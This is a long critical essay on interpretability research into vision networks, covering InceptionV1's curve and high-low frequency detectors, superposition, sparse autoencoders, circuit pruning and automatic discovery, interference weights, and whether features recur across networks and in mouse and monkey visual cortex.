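$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left( c_\omega \cos \omega\theta + s_\omega \sin \omega\theta \right)$$

The first wave, with $\omega = 1$, repeats once per full turn and accounted for 59% of the variance. The second repeats every 180 degrees and accounted for 18%, and the third repeats every 120 degrees and accounted for 12%. Fel and colleagues suggest that neurons that respond equally to a curve and its 180-degree rotation are responding to the second wave. On this account, some double-curve neurons would not be storing two unrelated features.

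The result is also compatible with separate curve detectors. Ten neurons with smooth, evenly spaced bumps of activity would trace a closed loop too, with slow waves accounting for most of its variance. Sixteen dimensions are enough to give each of the ten neurons its own axis. Fel and colleagues report that the pattern is far from random, but orderly detectors would also produce a non-random pattern. So "ten detectors" and "one manifold" may be two descriptions of the same activations. The manifold description is more compact, and it explains why the number of detectors depends on the method.

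Blocks did recover known structure better in an artificial test. Fel and colleagues added together points from several circles, spheres and other shapes, then measured how much of each shape's variance the methods could reconstruct. Their methods reached 93–97%, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They had generated the data to fit their methods' assumptions, so the result shows how well the methods work if those assumptions hold. For InceptionV1, they predict that deeper layers will represent how a contour bends together with where it lies on an object. That would be the kind of composition the hypothesis describes, and testing it would require applying the method to more than curves.

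Autoencoders also don't always remove the mixing, so a sparse feature can still be polysemantic. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the final stage of a newer convolutional network that classifies aircraft, and found the features only partly interpretable. This was a small student project, so it is weak evidence against the approach as a whole.

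### Training a network with fewer connections

The other remedy is to discourage mixing during training. The language models with mostly zero weights, mentioned earlier, were designed for this. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each of their neurons has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network. This discourages spreading a feature over many neurons. If a feature occupies ten neurons, every later neuron that uses it may have to devote ten of its few dozen connections to it.

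The researchers tested the models on simple tasks and removed as much of each network as they could without losing the behaviour. One task was to close a quoted string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit has a neuron that detects any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double ones. A later component finds the earlier mark and copies its type to the end. This circuit works with the rest of the model removed, and the model fails at the task without the circuit's few connections.

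This test is stronger than any the thread reports for the dog-head circuit, because it measures whether the explained connections are both sufficient and necessary. But matching quotation marks is a much easier task than recognising a dog. OpenAI also found that, for a model of fixed size, more zero weights made the circuits simpler but the model less capable, although larger models improved both simplicity and capability. More complicated behaviours were harder to explain completely, and large parts of the models remain unexplained.

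These experiments used only language models. A sparse image classifier that detected dogs by combining snouts and ears would show that a network can solve the task by combining readable features. InceptionV1 could still have solved it differently, because its training did not require its connections to be sparse.

### From neurons to directions

The front page's claim that each neuron builds its own meaningful feature fails in the higher layers. A single clear case like 4e:55 refutes it as a universal claim, and the car circuit suggests that such cases aren't accidents. But Olah and colleagues made their own claim about directions from the start, so the move to directions isn't an excuse made up after the hypothesis failed.

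Allowing any direction to count as a feature makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. A layer has a fixed number of neurons but infinitely many directions, and someone free to choose any of them can probably find one that fits the explanation they prefer. Sparse autoencoders limit this freedom because their training selects directions by how well a few of them at a time reproduce the activations. Training an autoencoder on mixed4c also doesn't use the weights that lead to mixed4d. If its features had sensible weights to the features of a separate autoencoder trained on mixed4d, with the right signs and in the right positions, the training method couldn't have produced that pattern. This would be good evidence that the network composes features in superposition.

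So far there are only a few examples of this. One is Bozoukov's path through mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. Another, which Bozoukov cites, is a circuit between mixed5a and mixed5b that Gorton found with autoencoders. Neither has been tested as thoroughly as the curve detectors.

If features are manifolds, the hypothesis would change further. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a function that gives one number per image, but a curve feature with orientation as an internal coordinate needs at least two numbers. The connection between two such features is a table of weights at each position. Later features could still combine earlier ones in an intelligible way. For example, a circle feature could join curves whose orientations turn steadily around a centre. Networks would then still build abstract features out of simpler ones, but they would build with manifolds rather than neurons or single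 directions.

It would also be much more work to check. The 512 neurons of mixed4c and the 528 of mixed4d form about 270,000 pairs, while the 8,192 and 8,448 features in Bozoukov's autoencoders for the same layers form about 69 million. Explaining a single image is far more manageable, because only 32 features are active at any position, but a small group of people could no longer go through all the connections by hand.

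## How much of the network do the traced circuits explain?

Researchers who explain a network by hand may never get to most of its neurons, or their explanations may predict little about what the network does. They could give every neuron in InceptionV1 a plausible name and still have no idea which photographs the network will misclassify. They could also predict exactly what removing one neuron will do without understanding any of the others.

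### Three thousand neurons

According to Olah's slides from June 2020, the Circuits group understood about 3,000 of about 10,000 neurons "quite well" and had covered about 80% of early vision.

Eighty per cent of the 1,056 neurons in early vision is about 845, which leaves roughly 2,155 understood neurons in the higher layers. If the network has 10,000 neurons, the group understood 24% of those above early vision. If we count only the 5,808 output channels, the share is 45%. Either way, most neurons in the higher layers had no good explanation, and these are the layers where people most doubt the composition hypothesis.

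The share of readable connections is lower still, because people can read a connection's weight only if they understand the neurons at both ends. If the group understood 80% of the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers, it could read 64% of the connections between them. With 45% it could read about 20%, and with 24% about 6%.

The slides don't define "quite well", and the group hadn't studied all neurons equally closely. Olah aimed to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1, but many in early vision got only a few minutes. The group suspected that some of its neuron families were real, but regarded many others as convenient categories or had little confidence in them.

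Many neurons in mixed3b are hard to label even roughly, because they have no simple description in terms of lines or textures but aren't specific to an object either. Some seem to be on the way to detecting a part of an animal's body, but still respond to many other things. They could be half-built snout detectors, which defenders of the hypothesis would expect halfway up a hierarchy, even if people have no word for them. But neurons with no coherent function would look much the same. The weights could help distinguish the two. If a snout detector in mixed4a relies on such a neuron at the position where the snout should be, the neuron is probably a half-built snout detector.

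The thread's last articles came out in 2021, so the group may have understood more neurons by the end than it had in June 2020. In his slides, Olah sets the challenge of fully understanding a single network, says that nobody yet understands any non-trivial one, and asks how to formalize the goal. Later researchers have mostly tried to automate the search for circuits, which is slow by hand.

### Predicting what an edit will do

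Olah and colleagues knew that people might find their work too qualitative to count as science. The field had no agreed way to judge an explanation of a network. Some researchers wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and others wanted to study whether the methods helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed following the natural sciences and making claims about a particular object that observations could prove false. They thought circuits suited this approach because researchers can test an explanation of a circuit by editing its weights. If the circuit is small enough, they can predict the effect of an edit mathematically.

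In "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits", Chris Olah and his colleagues acknowledged that claims about circuits, though rigorous, cover much less than claims about the whole network's behaviour. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits.

How demanding the test is depends on what someone predicts. If a weight changes by $\Delta w$, and the earlier neuron's activation at that position is $a$, the later neuron's pre-activation changes by exactly

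$$\Delta z = \Delta w \cdot a$$

Anyone can calculate this without knowing what either neuron detects. An edit tests an interpretation only if the interpretation leads to a prediction about images.

The account of the curve detectors leads to a testable prediction. If someone deleted the negative weights connecting early detectors with the opposite orientation to 3b:379, that unit should start to respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and slightly more strongly to curves at its preferred orientation. In the simplified example given earlier, these weights changed the echo of an opposite curve from 0.3 to −0.7. If the unit didn't respond as predicted, the group's account of the inhibition would be wrong.

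Another test of this kind removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, which made the network misclassify animals facing right. Olah's slides give this test and the hand-written curve network as two answers to how the group knows it isn't fooling itself. Researchers could easily turn this example into a measurement by showing the network each photograph and its mirror image, so that the same animals face both ways. If removing the neuron lowered accuracy from 80% to 60% for animals facing right and from 80% to 78% for animals facing left, 18 points of the loss would depend on direction. If accuracy fell to 60% for both, the neuron would matter for recognising animals, but there would be no reason to call it right-facing.

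### Weak hypotheses and selected examples

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that researchers rely too much on intuition drawn from individual examples and the apparent meaning of single neurons. They thought this risked creating an illusion of progress, and in some cases had already created one. Morcos had led the earlier study which found that a neuron's selectivity for one class is a poor guide to its importance.

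This criticism applies much more to some of the Circuits group's work than to the rest. "This neuron has something to do with curves" is a weak hypothesis, because almost every photograph contains a curve and almost any response would fit. "This neuron responds less as a curve turns away from its preferred orientation, whatever the curve's colour" is stronger, because a single experiment could refute it. The group ran that experiment for the curve detectors but reported none like it for the dog-head detectors. For most of the 3,000 neurons, the group doesn't seem to have said what result would have shown that a label was wrong.

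Leavitt and Morcos also recognised that removing one neuron at a time is only a partial remedy, because a neuron may matter only in combination with others. Researchers have since written programs that choose groups of neurons or connections to remove or keep.

### Thirteen kernels out of 12,864

The car circuit in *Zoom In* consists of one neuron in mixed4c and its connections from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Chris Hamblin, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez asked what justifies ignoring all the other connections, and how closely the simplified circuit matches the original neuron. They also pointed out that the circuit covers only one layer of computation, so it doesn't explain how the network detects wheels.

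Their method looks for a small set of connections, running all the way back to the pixels, that keeps one neuron's activations almost unchanged. It works with kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another. It can keep or delete a kernel but can't retrain it. There are far too many combinations to test, so the method gives each kernel a score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Each kernel contributes a grid of values $a_{h,w}$ to the next neuron's sum. If $f$ is the activation that the researchers want to preserve, the kernel's score is

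$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \left| a_{h,w}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}} \right|$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. A high score means that the kernel passes on a strong signal and that $f$ is sensitive to it. A kernel with large weights gets a low score if its input is nearly always inactive.

The researchers tested 60 neurons in each of several networks, including AlexNet and an Inception network, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels and correlated the pruned version's activations with the original neuron's. Choosing kernels by scores of this kind worked better than keeping those with the largest weights.

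The most extreme illustrated example is neuron 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. Of the 12,864 kernels that lead to it, 13 were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the originals, so the whole circuit fits into one diagram. Other neurons needed many more kernels. In a version of AlexNet trained to use fewer connections, all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 when half of the kernels remained. When the researchers removed many more, the correlation stayed high for some neurons and fell quickly for others.

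### Small circuits and meaning

A good match shows that the deleted kernels add little to the neuron's response on these photographs. It doesn't show that the neuron means anything, because the 13 kernels could connect neurons nobody can describe and still reproduce the activations. In this case, though, the small circuit appears to check for a magenta dot to the right of the centre. The feature visualization of the full neuron looks much more complicated, so either the visualization shows details that hardly matter for photographs, or the pruned circuit has lost details that matter for a few of them.

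A correlation across random photographs is a poor way to find out which. Even at a correlation of 0.95, about 10% of the variation in the neuron's activations is unexplained, and all of it could come from one kind of image. The sample contained two photographs per class, so a second function limited to one breed of dog would have shown up in only two of the 2,000 photographs. The researchers also used the same photographs to choose the kernels and to calculate the correlations, which probably makes the match look somewhat better than it would on new photographs.

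Pruning is more informative when it tests a specific idea. A neuron in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the faces and cylinders shared a hidden property, the same kernels should produce both responses. The researchers pruned the network once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to metal. Each small circuit kept its own response and lost the other, and the two circuits shared kernels in the first layer but diverged after that. When the researchers instead mixed the images, split them at random and pruned for each group, the resulting circuits were nearly the same. This is better evidence of two separate features in one neuron than the visualization of 4e:55.

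The same approach provides evidence for composition in a circle detector in AlexNet's fourth layer. The researchers drew arcs of different sizes and orientations, then pruned the network to preserve the response to a single arc. The resulting circuit still worked for arcs of other sizes but not for arcs at other angles. Circuits for two different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels. The neuron therefore seems to combine separate detectors for different parts of a circle. Other small circuits inhibit it when the image contains right-angled corners, which may help the network distinguish circles from squares.

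### The car circuit, found automatically

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, started from a concept instead of a neuron. Someone supplies images of the concept, and a program scores every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. For an earlier neuron $m$ and a later neuron $n$, the score over $N$ images is

$$A_{mn} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x |a_m(x)|\, \frac{\partial \lVert a_n(x) \rVert}{\partial a_m(x)}$$

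The first factor is how active the earlier neuron is on image $x$, and the second is how much the later neuron's response changes if that activity rises slightly. The program keeps a fixed number of neurons per layer, choosing those with the highest total when their scores with the neurons kept in neighbouring layers are added up. It sweeps back and forth through the layers until the selection stops changing.

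The program was given 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and five neurons per layer. It recovered all four neurons of the hand-traced car circuit, including the car detector 4c:447, and found more neurons for car features in each of the three layers it covered. This is good evidence that the Circuits group had identified neurons that matter for cars, but it also shows that the group's diagram was incomplete and that 4c:447 isn't the only car detector in its layer.

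To test whether such circuits affect the network's classifications, Rajaram and colleagues made a dataset called CatFish. Each image combines pictures from two ImageNet classes on a plain background, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and the label names the pair. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 20 pairs built from ten classes. Then they cut the connections in the circuit for one concept and measured accuracy on the pairs that contain it. Cutting the circuits the program found lowered accuracy the most, and cutting the most active neurons lowered it less. Cutting random neurons, or the neurons with the largest weights, made almost no difference.

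The errors were also the kind that the interpretation predicts. After cutting the sports-car circuit, the researchers showed the network images of a sports car with a loafer. The network was about equally likely to choose any of the pairs that include a loafer, so it still recognized the loafer but no longer the car. Olah described this kind of specific damage for the head-and-neck detector, but here the researchers measured it.

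The result for large weights is weak evidence against the circuits that the Circuits group traced by hand. The group did rank connections by size, and Rajaram and colleagues describe the comparison as following its method. But the group began with a neuron it had already identified and looked for the largest weights leading into it. There is little reason to expect a program that chooses neurons by weight size, without such a starting point, to find the ones for tabby cats.

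CatFish also makes composition easier to find than ordinary photographs would. Rajaram and colleagues found that the circuit for a pair of concepts overlaps heavily with the circuits for its two members, but the network had trained on labels that combine two concepts. Combining "tabby" and "pyjamas" into "tabby with pyjamas" is also much simpler than combining fur, ears and a snout into a dog.

The same method produced a useful edit in CLIP, which people can mislead by adding text to a picture. On traffic lights overlaid with the name of the wrong colour, CLIP was right 3% of the time. Removing a circuit that detects text, which involved 6% of the edges in one layer, raised its accuracy to 87%. "Text detector" evidently describes the circuit's contribution well, but the experiment doesn't show how CLIP builds letters out of lines.

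### Several circuits for one photograph

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, objected that a single circuit for a class merges many different concepts. Their program starts from one photograph and picks out the neurons whose activation for it is in the top 1% across the dataset. From each of these it looks for links to the next layer, using two tests. The program sets the earlier neuron to zero and measures how far the later neuron's activation falls. It also compares the sets of images that activate the two neurons most, $T_1$ and $T_2$, by calculating

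$$\frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1|}$$

A link has to score well on both tests. The program then repeats the search from each new neuron until it finds no more links. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

Kwon and colleagues removed these circuits from four networks and measured the average logit, a class score before the network converts it into a probability. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and removed the same number of neurons in each comparison.

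| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Random neurons removed | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Neurons outside the circuits removed | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |
| Circuits removed | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |

Removing the circuits did far more damage, but this may have little to do with the links between neurons. Each circuit starts from a neuron that responds unusually strongly to the photograph, and losing such neurons would probably lower the score even if the links didn't matter. A fairer comparison would remove equally active neurons that the program hadn't linked. The experiment also doesn't show that the circuits alone can maintain the score. To test that, the researchers would have to keep the circuits and remove everything else.

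The overlap test also accepts only links between neurons that respond to similar images, so the circuits will look coherent to people whatever the rejected links do. In a study with 33 participants, more than 90% found the connections appropriate. That is weak evidence that the network's connections make sense in general, because the program had already discarded the ones most likely to look odd. The test may also hide composition. The photographs that most excite a curve detector might hardly overlap with those that most excite a face detector, even if the network uses curves to detect faces.

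### Would other photographs give the same circuit?

The circuits these programs find also depend on the photographs used. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) notes that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change a circuit unpredictably. A circuit found from photographs of crocodiles on land may work badly for crocodiles in water. In the paper's example, an ordinary method included a neuron for birds in the circuit for African crocodiles.

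Their remedy is to delete each photograph at random with probability $p$, search for the circuit using the rest, and repeat this many times. A neuron belongs to the final circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and it stays out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method makes no decision. With high confidence, its decisions won't change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ photographs, where

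$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For instance, if $p$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.95, the guarantee covers five photographs. On images unlike the usual ImageNet photographs, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. These best cases come from ResNets and a vision transformer.

Stability is a reasonable requirement, but a stable circuit can still be misleading. If nearly all of the crocodile photographs show water, a neuron for water will stay in the circuit however five of them are changed. The guarantee excludes neurons that are there only because of a few chance photographs, but not neurons for things that appear with crocodiles in most photographs.

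### Interference weights

The Circuits group read the weights directly, which avoids this dependence on examples because the weights are the same for every photograph. But this method has a different problem, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic. Some connections arise only because features share neurons. The earlier example of 4e:55 included one, where a weight meant for car fronts also made cat faces count as evidence for buses.

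A rough calculation shows how much features could interfere with one another. Suppose a layer of 832 neurons represents 13,312 features in random directions, and a neuron in the next layer reads out one of them with a weight of 1. Its effective weight from each of the others is the cosine similarity between the two directions, typically about 0.03 in size. If 31 other features are active on a photograph, each with an activation of 1, their effects mostly cancel and shift the neuron's input by about 0.2, which the network can probably tolerate.

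The same neuron looks impossible to interpret from its weights. It has one useful weight and 13,311 interference weights, which make up 94% of the total squared weight. About 50 of the interference weights are larger than 0.1 in magnitude, so if the neuron also had a useful weight of 0.1 from another feature, nobody could pick it out by size.

This is why it's much easier to explain one example than the model in general. For one example, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influenced each other and the output, and ignore the inactive ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying such graphs. They now regard these weights as a central issue for any account of circuits that holds across inputs.

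A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series about the inner workings of language models, identifies an interference weight in a trained language model by measuring the weight's effect on the training loss. The note reports helpful and harmful weights at every size, so someone who looks only at the largest weights can miss important circuits.

The curve circuit is probably among the least affected parts of InceptionV1, because its neurons are fairly pure and the hand-written network supports the group's reading of the main weights. In mixed4e, where one neuron can respond to both cats and cars, a large weight is a less reliable guide. Weight size was also a poor guide to importance in the pruning experiments, which fits this concern, but a large weight from a rarely active neuron would have looked unimportant too. Researchers could test these two explanations by removing individual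 weights from InceptionV1 and measuring the loss on its training images. The loss should fall slightly if the weight was harmful interference and rise slightly if it was useful but rarely needed.

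## Do the same features and circuits form in other networks?

Most of the circuits that researchers have traced in detail are in InceptionV1, a single network from 2014. If other networks learn different features, or connect them differently, we can learn little about deep learning in general from InceptionV1's curve circuit.

Olah and colleagues compared the study of neural networks to biology. If every species had cells with completely different organelles, biologists would probably study a few important species instead of cells in general. Researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if the same features recur in every network, but if they mostly don't, researchers would have to repeat the work on InceptionV1 for each new network.

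### What the Circuits thread found elsewhere

In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, and showed examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. This evidence, which they called anecdotal, led them to suspect that universality was true, but they couldn't tell whether these features were typical.

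The group later looked for a less obvious feature. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports neurons in three other networks that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other:

| Network | Layer | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

Depth here is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The similarity is striking, but AlexNet has so few layers that the ones on either side of its second layer are at roughly 14% and 43%. The second layer, where the detectors are, is the closest to 33%.

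In each network, the detectors are single neurons, and together they cover all orientations. The group also factorized the weights leading to the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In all three, it found the same two components as in InceptionV1, one for high frequencies and one for low, with nearly opposite spatial arrangements. This is the thread's best evidence for universality because it covers both what the feature responds to and how the networks build it. But the group recognised the components in the other networks only from their feature visualizations, whereas in InceptionV1 it had also tested them with artificial patterns.

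Nearly all of these networks learned from ImageNet, so they may share features because they were trained on the same photographs. The obvious check is AlexNet trained on Places instead, but the group found only "candidate" detectors in that network, for three orientations.

### Similar responses, different features

Other researchers had already found highly correlated neurons in different networks. Olah and colleagues thought a sceptic could reasonably dismiss this, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body would be highly correlated even though they differ in important ways.

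Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs. A neuron in one network responds only to these 100, and a neuron in another responds to them and to ten photographs of furry rugs. If each neuron is either on or off, their correlation is 0.95. Only the rug photographs show that the first neuron detects dogs and the second detects texture, and a smaller sample might not include any rugs.

To establish universality, Olah and colleagues wanted researchers first to characterise several features well enough to show that the same ones form in many networks. They would then find matching features over several layers and show that the weights between them have the same structure. For curves, they could check whether early curve detectors in VGG19 excite later ones along an arc and inhibit later ones of the opposite orientation. The comparison would need care because VGG19 uses 3×3 windows, so an arc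 that fits into one 5×5 window in InceptionV1 might need two layers in VGG19. For comparison, researchers would also have to know how similar the weights between loosely related neurons usually are.

Neurons can also fail to match even when two networks contain the same information. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), early research found that independently trained networks share some individual features, as well as groups of features that their neurons represent along different axes. For example, one network might have neurons for two independent features $u$ and $v$, while another has neurons that compute $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ before the ReLU. If $u$ and $v$ vary equally, every neuron in the second network has a correlation of only about 0.71, in absolute value, with every neuron in the first, though the networks carry exactly the same information. Universality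 could therefore hold for directions even when individual neurons don't match.

### What 162 vision models have in common

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared networks without matching neurons at all. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 models and measured how similar each model's second-to-last layer made every pair of photographs. They then approximated each table of similarities $S$ as

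$$S \approx W W^\top, \qquad W \ge 0$$

where $W$ has one row per photograph and 50 columns. Each column is a "dimension" that gives every photograph a score. One might score animals highly, and another might score red things highly. Because all models saw the same photographs, Mahner and colleagues could pair up the dimensions of any two models and compare the scores directly. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

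The most universal dimension scored 0.54, a substantial overlap given that repeated runs of the analysis on the same model typically reach only about 0.84. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the agreement comes from training. Differences in architecture, training data, objective, size and accuracy didn't explain which dimensions were universal.

Mahner and colleagues also asked people to look at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions. People found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped photographs by what they showed. The same analysis at three earlier depths showed that this kind of grouping increased towards the end of the network. This supports the claim that features become more abstract with depth, and covers many more networks than the AlexNet measurements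 did.

This isn't evidence about neurons, though, because the analysis would give the same answer whether or not any neuron meant anything. Rotating a layer's activations would turn every neuron into a mixture of the original ones but leave the similarities unchanged. People could interpret most of the universal dimensions, but each model also had many of its own that they couldn't interpret, and the uninterpretable dimensions mattered just as much for reconstructing the model's similarities.

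### Curves in the monkey's brain

Brains are a harder test of universality because they differ from artificial networks in almost every respect. In macaques, the best comparison for the curve detectors is area V4, partway along the visual pathway.

*The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* describes a study in which Pasupathy and Connor recorded the responses of 109 V4 neurons to 366 shapes. Most of the neurons responded to very different shapes that had a similar piece of boundary at one position, and none preferred a single overall shape. In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, Tang, Song and colleagues (2020) found patches of V4, less than a millimetre across, where neurons preferred curved contours to straight ones. Within these patches, neurons that preferred circles and neurons that preferred particular curve orientations formed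 smaller clusters, although neighbouring neurons still varied a lot.

*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested AlexNet with simple shapes like these and found many units that responded much as V4 neurons in monkeys do, although AlexNet was not trained on the shapes. Close matches were common only in the middle and deeper layers, because units in earlier layers responded less consistently when a shape moved.

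V4 neurons loosely resemble 3b:379. Both respond according to the orientation and curvature of a boundary, but a V4 neuron's response also depends on where that boundary lies on the shape, for example whether a bulge is at the top or on the right. The Circuits group's drawings mainly varied a curve's orientation and radius, so they don't show whether the same is true of 3b:379.

Some evidence suggests that monkeys process features in a similar order too. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes images that strongly activate neurons at different stages. The images for the earliest stage contain black and white contours, those for V4 are more curved, and those for later stages contain features typical of animals. But the study used AlexNet units that respond most to curves to measure how curved each image was, so it is a less independent comparison between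 brains and networks. The average differences were also small. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the extent of the match between artificial and biological networks controversial.

### Fine and smooth texture in the mouse

Biologists had found curve detectors in brains before anyone found them in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues thought the evidence for universality would be much stronger if researchers found a feature in an artificial network first and biologists then discovered it in animals. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

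A possible match in mice first appeared in a 2023 preprint, later published as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 5,100 photographs to each mouse, recorded thousands of neurons, and trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. They then used the network to generate 20 images for each neuron. The images had to differ as much as possible while each kept a predicted response of at least 85% of the neuron's strongest. This is much like feature visualization with a penalty for similarity, except that the researchers also showed the images to the same mice to check the result.

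For many neurons, one part of the images always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. Images that the researchers built this way produced 86% of the response to the original 20 images, compared with only 31% for images with one texture throughout.

About three-quarters of the neurons preferred finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part. To see whether this helps detect boundaries, Ding, Tran and colleagues took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with stripes of different widths and orientations. According to the model, 99.1% of neurons responded most to an image containing a boundary. The stripes on the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in width for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. They conclude that these neurons closely parallel high-low frequency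 detectors.

There are also clear differences:

| | InceptionV1 | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Fine side | Fine detail in general | Any piece of one preferred texture |
| Smooth side | Smooth patterns in general | One particular pattern |
| How common | 15 of 256 neurons in mixed3a | Finer detail in the variable part for about three-quarters of 1,200 neurons |
| Inputs | Two groups of texture neurons | Unknown |

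The difference on the smooth side matters most. When the researchers replaced the fixed pattern with pieces of random photographs, the neurons' response fell to 55%, so these neurons need a specific pattern as well as a change in frequency. The predicted responses to natural images also depended only weakly on frequency, with typical correlations of 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

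The boundary tests used only the model, which is itself a convolutional network and so might make mouse neurons look more like InceptionV1's than they are. The responses in living mice, and the similar images that a different model architecture produced, are evidence that the two-part structure doesn't come from this bias, but they don't provide such evidence for the preference for frequency boundaries. The evidence suggests that mice and networks use the same cue to find the edges of objects, but it doesn't show that they have the same detector or the same circuit.

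The mouse study also offers some evidence for a hierarchy in the wiring. Using a map of synapses, Ding, Tran and colleagues compared 706 connected pairs of neurons with pairs that lay close together but weren't connected. They measured how much a neuron's preferred images could vary, on a scale from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. On average, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher than the sending neuron in connected pairs and 0.14 higher in the others. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that later neurons tolerate more variation because they combine input from neurons that tolerate less. But the difference due to the connections is only about 0.02, and all the connected pairs started from the same 19 sending neurons.

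### Layers that refine instead of build

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 are a problem for the usual account of depth. A plain layer replaces its input with something new. A block in a residual network adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, collected findings that are hard to reconcile with the idea that every layer computes a new level of features. Other researchers had found that removing any one layer from a plain 15-layer VGG network, which sorted small images into ten classes, raised its error to about 90%, no better than guessing. Removing a layer from a residual network usually did little harm, and changing the order of layers in a 110-layer residual network raised the error only gradually. If every layer built its features from those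 of the layer before, removing or reordering layers should have severely damaged the residual networks' performance too.

Small corrections by each block would explain this. Suppose a channel starts at 3 and three blocks add 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, which gives 3.4. Without the second block the result is 3.5, which later layers can probably still use. The order of the blocks doesn't matter either if each correction depends little on the others.

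Greff and colleagues proposed that the blocks within one stage of the network all estimate the same features, and that each block improves the estimate. New kinds of features appear between stages, where the size of the grid and the number of channels change. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value that the stage is approaching, then the average error over many images should be zero:

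$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

They checked this by running 5,000 photographs through a 50-layer residual network. The average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block.

An average of zero is weak evidence by itself. A channel could output 1 for one half of the images after the first block and for the other half after the second, so its average would stay the same even though the feature had changed completely. The shrinking spread is more informative, but nobody knows the true value of $A_i$. If the stage's final output is used instead, later blocks will tend to be closer to it simply because fewer corrections remain.

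*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) found that, within the same networks, lower blocks changed the representation a lot while higher blocks mostly refined it. Removing a lower block sometimes did severe damage.

This rules out a new level of abstraction at every layer, at least for residual networks. But Greff and colleagues point out that the usual account never strictly required this, and that a network can take several layers to compute one level. Even InceptionV1, which has no residual connections, seems to do some refining. Its curve detectors in mixed3b detect much the same thing as those in mixed3a, but over a larger area and without the weak response to the opposite curve.

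Residual networks also build some features from simpler ones. The high-low frequency detectors in ResNetV2-50 get their two components from the convolution directly before them. Judging by the layer's name, both convolutions are in the first block of the second stage, which is about where Greff and colleagues would expect new features to appear.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have residual connections too. Every layer can compare any two patches of the image, so their design doesn't require them to start with small features. Shah says in a talk abstract that their receptive fields still grow with depth. EVA-CLIP's results on the visual anagrams also fit the usual account better than ResNet-50's.

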